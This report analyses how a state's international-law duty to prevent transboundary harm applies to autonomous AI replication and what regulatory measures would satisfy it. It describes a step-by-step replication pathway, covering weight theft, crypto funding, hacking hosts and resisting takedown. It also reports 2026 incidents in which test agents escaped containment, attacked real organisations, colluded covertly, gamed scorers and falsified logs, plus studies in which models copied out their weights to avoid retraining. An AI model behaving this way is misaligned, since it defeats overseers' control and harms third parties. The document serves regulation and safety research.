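# Regulatory measures that would satisfy a state's duty to prevent autonomous AI replication

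## The duty to prevent and the behaviour to be prevented

International law requires a state to use the means at its disposal to stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. This duty to prevent is customary law, so it binds a state whether or not that state has signed a treaty on the subject. It grew out of disputes over smelter fumes, sea mines and river pollution. The behaviour to be prevented here is autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains computing resources and runs a working copy of itself on them without human authorisation. Enough copies on enough machines could cause a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system.

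The duty to prevent is settled law, but no treaty or judgment mentions AI replication. The argument that the duty extends to self-copying AI systems rests on analogy, and no court has tested it.

### The duty to prevent

In *Trail Smelter* (1941), an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for the conduct of a smelter in Canada whose fumes caused damage in the United States. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summarises the award as holding that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, where the case is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

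In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and forty-five men died. In the resulting case, *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, could not establish who had laid the mines. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known of the minefield and warned nobody. The ICJ (1949) stated the general rule that a state may not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states.

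In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising two mills on their shared river. The ICJ (2010) traced the duty of prevention to *Corfu Channel* and held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

Each of these rulings depended on what a government owed its neighbours regarding events on its territory, and none required proof that the government itself had caused the harm. A developer's home state would be responsible for a runaway model on the same basis, through what its regulators did or failed to do.

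The duty is an obligation of conduct, which means that a court judges the state's efforts. Under an obligation of result, the state would be in breach as soon as the harm occurred. Suppose a state inspects its dams every year, orders repairs and checks that the owners make them, but a dam still fails in an extraordinary storm and floods the country downstream. The court would consider the inspections and repair orders, and the state would probably win. A state with an adequate inspection law but no inspectors would probably lose, because the *Pulp Mills* judges required "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcement as well as appropriate rules.

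This standard of care is called due diligence. The ICJ restated it in its advisory opinion on climate change, which is authoritative but not binding. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), a state must use all means reasonably available to it, but "cannot be under an obligation to succeed, whatever the circumstances".

Some duties require a specific act, and a state that omits it is in breach however hard it tried to prevent harm. Uruguay breached such a duty when it authorised pulp mills without first informing the joint river commission, as its treaty with Argentina required. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) gives the environmental impact assessment as another example. An official who designs AI rules should likewise expect a broad standard of care, judged on the facts, that includes a few specific acts the state must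 perform.

Coco and Dias argue that the *Corfu Channel* rule and the wider principle against transboundary harm are technology-neutral and therefore apply to AI. They also note that Finland, France and the Netherlands already refer to due diligence when discussing states' use of information technology. This makes the analogy fairly strong where copies running in one country break into computers in another. The people affected have suffered an intrusion, and it should matter little that software chose the target.

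The analogy is weaker where copies merely exist, rent servers and do lawful work. Nothing has yet violated another state's rights, so the *Corfu Channel* rule hardly applies. A lawyer would have to rely on the risk of future harm, and the ICJ developed that part of the law for the environment. The climate opinion offers some help, because the Court rejected several participants' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one state to its neighbour, and applied the duty to a diffuse global risk. But that risk was to the climate system, and applying the same reasoning to software would be a further step.

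### How a system would replicate

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone or anything that has them can run a copy. An agent is a model with software that lets it act, for instance by running programs or browsing the web.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) gave an early definition of the ability to replicate autonomously. An agent has this ability to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and change strategy when one fails. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the agent can steal its own weights, because someone else may already have leaked or stolen them. That was sensible for researchers who wanted to bound the danger from a model. A regulator has to include the theft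 as a fifth step, because a state can require developers to guard the weights.

1. The agent obtains the weights. It may copy them out of its developer's machines, or find them where a thief has leaked them. If the developer has published them for anyone to download, this step takes no skill at all.
2. It obtains computing power and money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe freelance work, mass-produced web content and trading as possible sources of income. The agent could keep the proceeds in a cryptocurrency wallet, which needs a cryptographic key and no verified human identity. It could also break into other people's machines and pay nothing.
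3. It installs and starts a copy. The ordinary tools with which engineers set up a remote server are enough to transfer the weights, the code, the access keys and the agent's stored memory.
4. It keeps the copy running. An agent that pays its own way must earn at least what it spends on computation, storage, outside services, transaction fees and failed attempts.
5. It resists removal. Copies on several providers' machines, in several countries, can replace those that a provider shuts down.

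An agent has to complete the first step, obtaining the weights, only once, because any copy can then supply the next. A failure to protect the weights may therefore be permanent. The other steps recur with every new copy, so a regulator who misses one copy gets another chance.

Qu and colleagues reduce the last two steps to a pair of inequalities. The agent funds itself if its expected revenue covers its operating costs:

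$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

The population of copies persists if new copies start faster than anyone removes them:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

A hypothetical example shows why the second condition is useful to an official. Suppose there are 100 copies, each of which starts a new one every ten days on average. If providers take twenty days on average to find and remove a copy, the population grows by about 5% a day and doubles in two weeks. If they take five days, it shrinks by about 10% a day and halves in a week. The population can therefore be reduced without catching every copy at once, by slowing the starts or speeding the removals until copies are removed faster than new ones start, although a single surviving set of weights could begin the process again.

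Qu and colleagues treat agents of this kind as a near-term possibility but accept that none yet meets their full definition. Agents still make mistakes on long tasks, and there is little evidence that one can support itself for long in realistic conditions. They describe several levels of independence. At the lowest, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power, and can end the agent by stopping a process or revoking a password. An agent one level higher pays its own bills but depends on a particular host or account, so closing that account disables it however much money it has. An agent that can copy itself no longer has that dependence. At the highest level, the agent also revises its own methods when platforms act against it.

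An AI agent can act without permission without replicating. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, calls those agents rogue but not sovereign. Their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, and someone could have cut the power to those machines as a last resort. A sovereign agent would run on computers that its developer does not control and pay for them itself, so cutting the power in one place would not stop it. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) similarly distinguishes breaking in and breaking out, which have already happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical.

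Each state's power to act also depends on where the weights are. While the developer holds them, the government with authority over that company can order a shutdown and expect it to work. Once copies run elsewhere, each state can command only the machines within its reach, and the developer's home state has lost its most effective means of control. Because the duty to prevent extends to the means at a state's disposal, it weighs most heavily on the home state before any escape. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ repeated that environmental damage is often irreversible, which makes vigilance and prevention more important. By analogy again, the same reasoning fits replication well. The states where copies end up also have a duty to prevent harm. A government that knows of a harmful copy on a local server is in something like Albania's position in *Corfu Channel*.

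### Where a regulator can act

A government can intervene at each step through the companies that supply what the step needs. The main instruments for developers are licensing, which requires prior permission from a public authority to begin or continue an activity, and containment, which means technical and organisational limits on what a system can reach during training, testing or use. For cloud providers, which rent out computing power, the main instruments are know-your-customer rules, which require them to verify who their customers are and look into suspicious use.

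| Step | Who can interrupt it | Measure | Where the measure fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Developer; data centre | Licensing of training, with security conditions; containment | Weights already public, leaked or stolen |
| Obtain computing power and money | Cloud provider; payment service | Know-your-customer rules; equivalent checks on payment accounts | Hijacked machines; cryptocurrency that passes through no intermediary |
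| Install and start a copy | Developer; cloud provider; data centre | Containment; checks on automated orders for computing power | Hosts in states without such rules |
| Keep the copy running | Cloud provider; payment service | Continuing customer checks; freezing of funds; incident reporting | Small accounts spread over many providers |
| Resist removal | Cloud provider; data centre; network operator | Shutdown orders; incident reporting; co-operation with foreign authorities | Copies on private devices or in unco-operative states |

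The table has no separate row for enforcement because every row depends on it. Under *Pulp Mills*, a state does not meet its duty of diligence by adopting a rule that nobody enforces.

Payment services are probably the least reliable place to intervene, though they look the most tempting. Qu and colleagues propose legal powers to freeze or seize an agent's funds, but note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. A freeze therefore works only where the money passes through an exchange or another regulated firm, or where a person still holds the wallet's key. People may commonly hold the key at the start, because a developer who launches agents for profit has a reason to keep a shared wallet that receives the agents' earnings. A court can order that developer to cut off the money.

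Cloud providers see more, and could watch for unusual patterns of automated purchasing or require a human check before a large order goes through. These measures would also catch some deliberate releases that licensing is likely to miss, because anyone who starts from published weights doesn't need to train a model and so never deals with the licensing authority. Hyperdimensional reports meetings with people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sustaining agents.

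Qu and colleagues think that control by providers and governments will affect how common such agents are, without ruling them out. Hyperdimensional goes further and calls their arrival inevitable under any regulation, though it allows that their number is uncertain and that their conduct depends partly on laws and institutions. Even if their arrival is inevitable, that is a poor defence for a state that did nothing, because an obligation of conduct requires reasonable steps to reduce the danger, even when the state cannot eliminate it. Having fewer copies that survive for less time would count as a reduction.

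A harder problem is that most of the table assumes copies will run in data centres or on rented servers. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that on 12 October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from spreading across poorly secured household devices, such as television boxes, with no central way to switch them off. The experiments fell well short of that. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that a very large model on a separate server directed the copying and installed a different, much smaller model on the simulated devices. If small models become able to spread this way on their own, customer checks at cloud providers will not stop them, because the copies will not need a cloud account. A state would need security requirements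 for the devices, and network operators able to spot infected ones and cut them off.

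## The legal test that a state's measures must pass

The most detailed guidance on what due diligence requires of a government concerns deep-sea mining.

In 2008 a company sponsored by Nauru applied to explore for minerals on the international seabed, where private companies need a state's backing. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, could not afford to mine for itself and feared that liability for an accident could exceed its assets. After Nauru raised the matter, the International Seabed Authority, which regulates the mining, put three questions to a specialist court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The chamber answered unanimously in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). The opinion is advisory and interprets one treaty, but the International Court of Justice has since drawn on it.

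A government that hosts an AI developer is in a position similar to Nauru's. A private company does the dangerous work, the damage may fall on other states, and those states will ask how well the government supervised the company.

### How much effort a state must make

The law of the sea treaty requires a sponsoring state to ensure that its contractor follows the rules. The Chamber held that the state must "exercise best possible efforts" to secure compliance and is liable for its own failure to make them. It rejected both the literal reading, which would make the state liable for every breach by its contractor, and the opposite view, that a state can disclaim responsibility for whatever a private company does. A state that claims compensation must also prove that damage occurred and that the sponsoring state's failure caused it, because the Chamber refused to presume causation.

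A state must take more care when an activity is more dangerous. Prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than extracting it, so a sponsoring state owes more care at each stage. The standard also rises as knowledge improves. The older seabed regulations required contractors to use the best available technology, while newer ones required best environmental practices, and the Chamber was willing to read the older text in light of the newer one. A government that regulates AI could likewise fall below the standard if its rules suited the models of two years ago and it has not reviewed them since.

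A state also may not wait for proof before acting. The Chamber held that due diligence applies even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, so long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and that a state which disregards them is in breach. This is the precautionary approach, under which uncertainty does not excuse delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) agreed with the passage and applied it to every state's customary duty to prevent environmental harm.

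### The form the measures must take

In its third question, the Seabed Authority asked which measures a sponsoring state must take. The Chamber declined to draft a model law because policy choices belong to governments, but it limited which measures they could choose.

A state needs laws and regulations, together with administrative measures that make companies follow them. A contract between the state and the company cannot replace these. Nobody else could rely on such a contract against the state, and since the parties need not publish it, other states might be unable to check what the company had agreed to do. The state must keep its measures in force for as long as the company's contract with the Authority runs, review them regularly, and make the company's obligations enforceable. The measures must also cover duties that outlast the exploration phase. The Chamber mentioned that national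 law could include active supervision, conditions on a company's finances and technical capacity, and penalties.

Within those limits, the measures need only be "reasonably appropriate", but the state must weigh its options objectively and in good faith, and its choice must be reasonable and not arbitrary. A government could probably defend choosing the cheaper of two ways to supervise a mine if it had compared them and stated its reasons. Without that comparison, the choice would be harder to defend.

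Much of this follows *Pulp Mills*, which the Chamber quoted. The ICJ said there that a state must adopt rules, enforce them with vigilance, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for instance by monitoring what they do. In 2024 the full International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said much the same about greenhouse gases. It said that a state needs legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and must be vigilant enough to make the system work. The ICJ adopted that passage a year later.

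### Permission, assessment and warning

The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, set out more detailed procedures in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 3 requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk. Article 5 requires it to pass the necessary legislation and set up suitable monitoring. Article 6 requires the state's prior authorisation for any hazardous activity or major change to one, and activities already under way need authorisation too. Article 7 requires the state to base each authorisation decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad.

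States have not turned the articles into a treaty, so each one binds only as far as it reflects custom. Article 3 has strong support, because both the Chamber and the ICJ have relied on the Commission's commentary to it. Article 7 also has good support. The ICJ held in *Pulp Mills* that a state has not exercised due diligence if it fails to assess an industrial project that may significantly harm its neighbour, and the court later extended the principle to other kinds of activity. Article 6 is less certain, because the ICJ's account of due diligence in the climate opinion contains no general requirement of prior permission, although an assessment would achieve little if the state had no power to refuse permission.

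That account lists seven elements: appropriate measures, scientific and technological information, international standards, the state's own capabilities, precaution, risk assessment, and notification and consultation. The duty arises before any harm occurs, and the probability and severity of the harm are considered together. A state must actively seek the scientific information it needs. If readily available technology would address a risk, the ICJ expects the state to use it, allowing for its cost and any new risks it brings.

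The Court gave states more discretion over procedure. Each state decides what an assessment contains, and it may be reasonable to assess the risk from emissions through general procedures that cover different forms of activity, though a particularly significant project needs its own assessment. A state must notify and consult other states when a planned activity puts them at risk and it cannot determine the right precautions without them. The Court treats whether a state has met the standard as an objective question, so a government's sincere belief that it did enough would probably not excuse it.

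### Seven questions for any set of measures

An official or a court could put the following questions to a state's measures.

1. Did the state assess the risk before the activity began, and did it act on plausible signs of danger without waiting for proof?
2. Do binding national rules cover every operator, public or private?
3. Does an operator need permission to start, and again to make a major change?
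4. Does a public authority monitor operators and enforce the rules in practice?
5. Are the measures as strict as the probability and severity of the harm require, given the available technology and the state's means?
6. Do the rules stay in force for as long as the danger lasts, and does the state revise them as knowledge and standards change?
7. Does the state warn and consult the other states that might suffer?

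A court would probably weigh most of the answers together, so close supervision might make up for a weak permit system. But a state can breach its duty of assessment or consultation even if its other measures are strong.

Suppose a company wants to store pesticide in tanks beside a river, a few kilometres upstream of a border. The government commissions a study, which predicts that a leak would poison the drinking water of a town in the next country. Parliament passes a law on chemical storage. The ministry consults the neighbouring government and grants a permit on condition that the company builds a wall around the tanks, and an inspector checks the wall on opening day. Ten years later, no inspector has returned. The law doesn't cover expansion, so the company has doubled the number of tanks without asking anyone. Cheap leak sensors have become common in the industry, but the rules don't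 mention them. One night a corroded tank leaks over the wall, and the town loses its water for a month.

The government does well on questions 1, 2 and 7. It fails question 3 because the company could double the danger without a new permit, question 4 because nobody inspected, and question 6 because the rules took no account of the sensors. Question 5 is arguable, since the wall may have been adequate for the original tanks. The neighbour would still have to prove causation, and could argue that a routine inspection would have found the corrosion. If the tank had burst because of a hidden flaw in the steel, the government's failures would be the same, but the claim for compensation would probably fail.

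### Whether the duty covers AI

All the law behind the seven questions comes from cases about minerals, mills and greenhouse gases. Coco and Dias observe that nobody has seriously questioned whether international law in general applies to AI. The dispute is over which rules apply, and Coco and Dias rely on two.

The first is the *Corfu Channel* rule, in which Coco and Dias take "knowingly" to include what the state should have known. Engineers have documented how AI fails in situations for which it was not trained, so a state that allows its use in such situations can hardly claim that the failure was unforeseeable. The second rule, which they call the no-harm principle, is the duty, described in the Commission's articles, to prevent significant transboundary harm. It is wider than the first. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious. The activity may be lawful,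 and a risk is enough to trigger the duty, even if it is a low probability of disaster.

The no-harm principle suits replication better, because it could cover a developer whose model has not yet escaped and copies that rent their servers honestly. However, the Commission limited its articles to physical uses of territory with physical effects abroad. Coco and Dias treat this as a practical limit on the drafting project rather than on the principle itself. They trace the principle to disputes about weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and quote the Commission's rapporteur, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had meant to limit the topic to ecology. They also list cases in which states or courts took account of non-physical harm: revenue lost when a boundary moved, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating a population. Two treaties apply a similar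 idea to communications. One covers electrical interference with other countries' telecommunications, and the other, from 1936, covers broadcasts that incite war.

The history is good evidence that nobody designed the principle for the environment alone, but much weaker evidence that states now accept it for software. Anxiety and relocation costs usually follow from a physical danger, such as radiation. The treaties can support either side, since states that believed customary law already restrained harmful broadcasts would have had less need to write a convention about them.

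The modern cases, however, are worded more narrowly. In *Pulp Mills* and in its 1996 and 2025 advisory opinions, the ICJ stated the duty of prevention in terms of damage to the environment. It could extend the duty to the climate because it regarded the climate system as an integral part of the environment, but a data centre's customers are not part of the environment. *Corfu Channel* is the exception among the leading cases because it concerned warships and mines, so it is the best starting point for a lawyer who wants to apply the duty to AI.

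The limit to physical harm may matter less for replication than it first appears, because the duty applies to the risk of harm and nobody can tell beforehand what an escaped system will do. It might disable a power grid or a hospital's equipment, which is physical damage, or steal money, which is not. A claimant could argue that the possibility of physical damage brings the development of such systems within the ordinary rule. A court would still have to accept the strained description of running a program as a physical use of territory.

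Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding for hostile computer activity, the nearest existing subject. Finland, France and the Netherlands refer to it as an obligation, whereas a UN group of government experts placed it among voluntary norms in 2015. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced that a binding rule specific to cyberspace existed, and the United Kingdom took a similar position in 2021. New Zealand added that any such rule should apply only where a state actually knows of the malicious activity. Coco and Dias answer that no special rule is necessary, because a patchwork of existing obligations already requires diligence whatever the technology. Their argument is logically sound, but custom depends on what states accept as law, and a court would have to take seriously the governments that withhold their acceptance.

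In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a separate argument based on precaution and human rights. Their concern is human extinction, and one danger they describe is an AI that spreads copies of itself across the internet, leaving no central switch that could turn it off. Their argument has three steps.

- Precaution has spread from environmental law to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, so it is now a general principle of international law.
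- The alarm among leading AI researchers meets the threshold of serious or irreversible damage, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all.
- The right to life obliges states to act against such threats, and human rights courts already have the jurisdiction to hear complaints.

Their best precedent is probably *Tătar v. Romania* (2009). The European Court of Human Rights invoked precaution in holding that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to seriously evaluate certain industrial risks or inform the public.

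The first step is the most doubtful, and Druzin and colleagues themselves cite some of the authorities against it. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that precaution had yet to be authoritatively formulated, at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised precaution as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, it applied only to the environment. Even the Chamber saw only a trend towards customary law in 2011, and the ICJ's approval in 2025 concerned environmental harm.

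Lawyers also disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. Some think it only permits a state to regulate under uncertainty, which gives the state a defence if, for example, a trading partner complains. Druzin and colleagues favour a stricter version, under which developers must understand a system's dangers before selling it. They concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ refused to read such a reversal into the treaty at issue in *Pulp Mills*. Critics of AI regulation such as the law professor John McGinnis object that it would sacrifice sure benefits to avoid speculative harms. Druzin and colleagues reply that, under the usual formula, measures must be cost-effective, which means that they must achieve the protection as cheaply as possible, not that the protection must be worth its cost. They add that Cass Sunstein, the best-known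 critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

Relying on the right to life avoids the dispute over physical harm, but human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction, so they are an awkward basis for a duty owed to neighbours. If a runaway system threatens everybody, the state must protect its own population, and its neighbours benefit as well. The right to life offers much less protection when all the victims are abroad.

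The argument for applying the *Corfu Channel* rule to AI is therefore the strongest, at least where copies break into foreign computers. The argument for applying the no-harm principle is reasonable where physical damage is possible and weak where the harm is purely financial or digital. Precaution is most useful as an element of due diligence, because it then applies wherever the no-harm principle does, whether or not it is a general principle of law.

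### What remains if only the narrower rule applies

If a court accepted the *Corfu Channel* rule for AI and refused to go further, the seven questions would shrink unevenly.

| Question | If the full duty applies | If only the *Corfu Channel* rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment | Seek out the risk in advance and act on plausible signs | Act on what the state knows or should know |
| 2. Binding rules | Rules for every operator | Enough legal power to stop harmful acts |
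| 3. Permission | Uncertain: Article 6 requires it, but the climate opinion states no general requirement | Falls away |
| 4. Supervision and enforcement | Continuous monitoring and enforcement | Enforcement once the state knows or should know; general monitoring is doubtful |
| 5. Strictness | Rises with probability and severity | Reasonable steps within the state's means |
| 6. Duration and review | Rules in force throughout, with regular revision | No duty to review, though new evidence changes what the state should know |
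| 7. Warning and consultation | Consult before the activity begins | Warn of a known danger, as Albania should have done |

Although prior permission is uncertain, it would be the most serious loss, because it is the only measure that lets a government stop a dangerous project before it starts. Questions 2 and 4 remain in part because, as Coco and Dias note, a state cannot use its lack of institutions as an excuse. It must set up at least the minimum government institutions that prevention requires.

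The narrow rule would also give neighbouring states fewer grounds to complain before an escape. According to Coco and Dias, a state breaches it only when an act against another state's rights takes place, and breaches the no-harm principle even later, after harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. The Chamber was stricter about the seabed, where it treated a state's failure to meet its obligations as a wrongful act even if no damage followed. The difference could be decisive for replication, because a neighbour that cannot object until copies are attacking its computers has missed the period in which the developer's government could still have shut the system down.

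If a court instead applied the full duty but limited it to physical damage, all seven questions would still apply to any AI activity that risked such damage. If the doubts of New Zealand and the United Kingdom prevailed, a victim of purely digital harm would have to look for another binding rule, and the seven questions would be only a guide to good practice.

Under the *Corfu Channel* rule alone, most cases would depend on the factual question of when the government knew, or should have known, that a system on its territory was copying itself into other people's computers.

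## Establishing what a state should know about replication risk

A state owes more care as the probability and severity of harm rise, so it needs to estimate both before choosing its measures. The probability depends partly on whether an AI system can copy itself (its capability) and partly on whether it would try (its propensity). Most published tests measure capability, usually by instructing the system to replicate. The incidents of July 2026 are better evidence of what agents do without being told to, although none involved replication.

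### Tests of separate skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published the RepliBench benchmark in 2025. The benchmark divides replication into four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families.

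That score is generous, because it counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

A model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts would score about 52% if it had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. This is a reasonable way to look for danger, since an escaped agent could also try repeatedly, but a government can learn little from the score about how reliably the model performs.

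AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to them. AISI added that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in practice or would try to. In the full study, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on simplified replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no spontaneous attempts.

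### The Fudan experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether a model could produce a working copy of itself. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes their first experiment. They gave two published models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, software tools for operating a computer. In one scenario, the model had to detect an approaching shutdown and copy itself beforehand. In the other, it had to make a copy that would make further copies. Over ten trials, the Meta model produced a separate, working copy in 50% of cases and the Alibaba model in 90%. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the models often fixed the problem themselves, sometimes by restarting the machine. In a later Fudan study, which Air and colleagues summarise, a smaller Alibaba model succeeded in 70% of attempts.

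Critics pointed out that the models were following orders and that the researchers had supplied the tools. The models also had direct access to the machine where the copy would run, so they did not have to break in or pay for anything. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* notes that the experiment fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, although the models did copy both their weights and their supporting software and adapted when something failed. The Fudan work is good evidence that copying is an ordinary technical task for a model that already has access to a suitable machine, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a model could escape.

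### Tests of complete replication in 2026

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested replication that also required a break-in. They told an agent to enter a vulnerable server, find login details and install a complete copy of a model with its controlling software. They counted an attempt as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cannot access their own weights, so agents running on those models installed one of Alibaba's published Qwen models instead.

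| Model directing the attempt | Release | Refusals | Working copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, copying itself | Published weights | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
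| Qwen3.6-27B, copying itself | Published weights | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Testing skills separately can mislead. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 attempts and copied the weights in 32, but only six copies worked. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15%, but Air and colleagues found that they could often get past a Qwen model's refusal by describing the task differently.

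In a further trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in turn. It received one instruction at the start and no further human help, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was a single demonstration. In repeated tests, the larger Qwen model produced a working copy in 9% of attempts at the second link of the chain and 6% at the third.

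The servers were easy targets. The agent knew their addresses, and each had one simple flaw, no defensive software and a processor powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads across a larger network. They built it around a published model small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU). In each of 15 trials, they released it on an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, and the longest line of descent reached seven generations. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after the model's training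 ended, and exploited them. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops it, but patching a fixed set of flaws would not have stopped this one.

The researchers planted common weaknesses across the network, and their software gave the model expert guidance during the attack. The worm had no means of hiding. Because people built and started the worm, the experiment is stronger evidence about deliberate release than about a model that escapes on its own.

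Anthropic's study of household devices is the weakest of the 2026 evidence on present danger, but it may be the most useful on future danger. The large model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The devices required no login, so Anthropic called the result an upper bound on real-world success. In a separate experiment, fifteen real television boxes costing about $55 each ran a mid-sized model together, but it produced only one word or fragment every two and a half seconds. Nobody has shown such a system spreading by itself among real household devices. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic expects small models to be capable of it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

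### Incidents that reached real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software store. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the program that scored their work. From 11 July about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

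Some agents also learned to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. A government that plans to rely on a developer's logs after an incident should know that the agent may have falsified them.

METR's account is limited because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit also excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, so METR's silence about stolen weights does not show whether any were stolen. Hyperdimensional's account, in which the weights never left OpenAI's computers, is more direct evidence. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*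 that the company left some matters undisclosed.

On 30 and 31 July, news emerged that Anthropic had found similar behaviour in its own tests. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that the models had reached the open internet from tests Anthropic believed were sealed, and had broken into three real organisations. One model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 systems before it was removed. Anthropic called this a failure of containment and contrasted it with OpenAI's case, in which the agents escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw.

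AISI then had its own incident during a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

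AISI did not consider this an escape, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible by permitted means. Those faults do not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day, 4 August.

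No public account of these incidents describes an agent copying its weights to an outside computer. The agents were trying to pass tests, and copying themselves would have done little to help. The incidents are indirectly relevant to replication because they show that a regulator can no longer safely assume a capable agent with no harmful instructions will keep to its task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

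### How much the sceptics' objections reduce the risk

Sceptics point out that the systems in the replication tests copied themselves because someone told them to. Air and colleagues cite some evidence of unprompted attempts. In one study, over half the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure from their workload and controlled a group of machines. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

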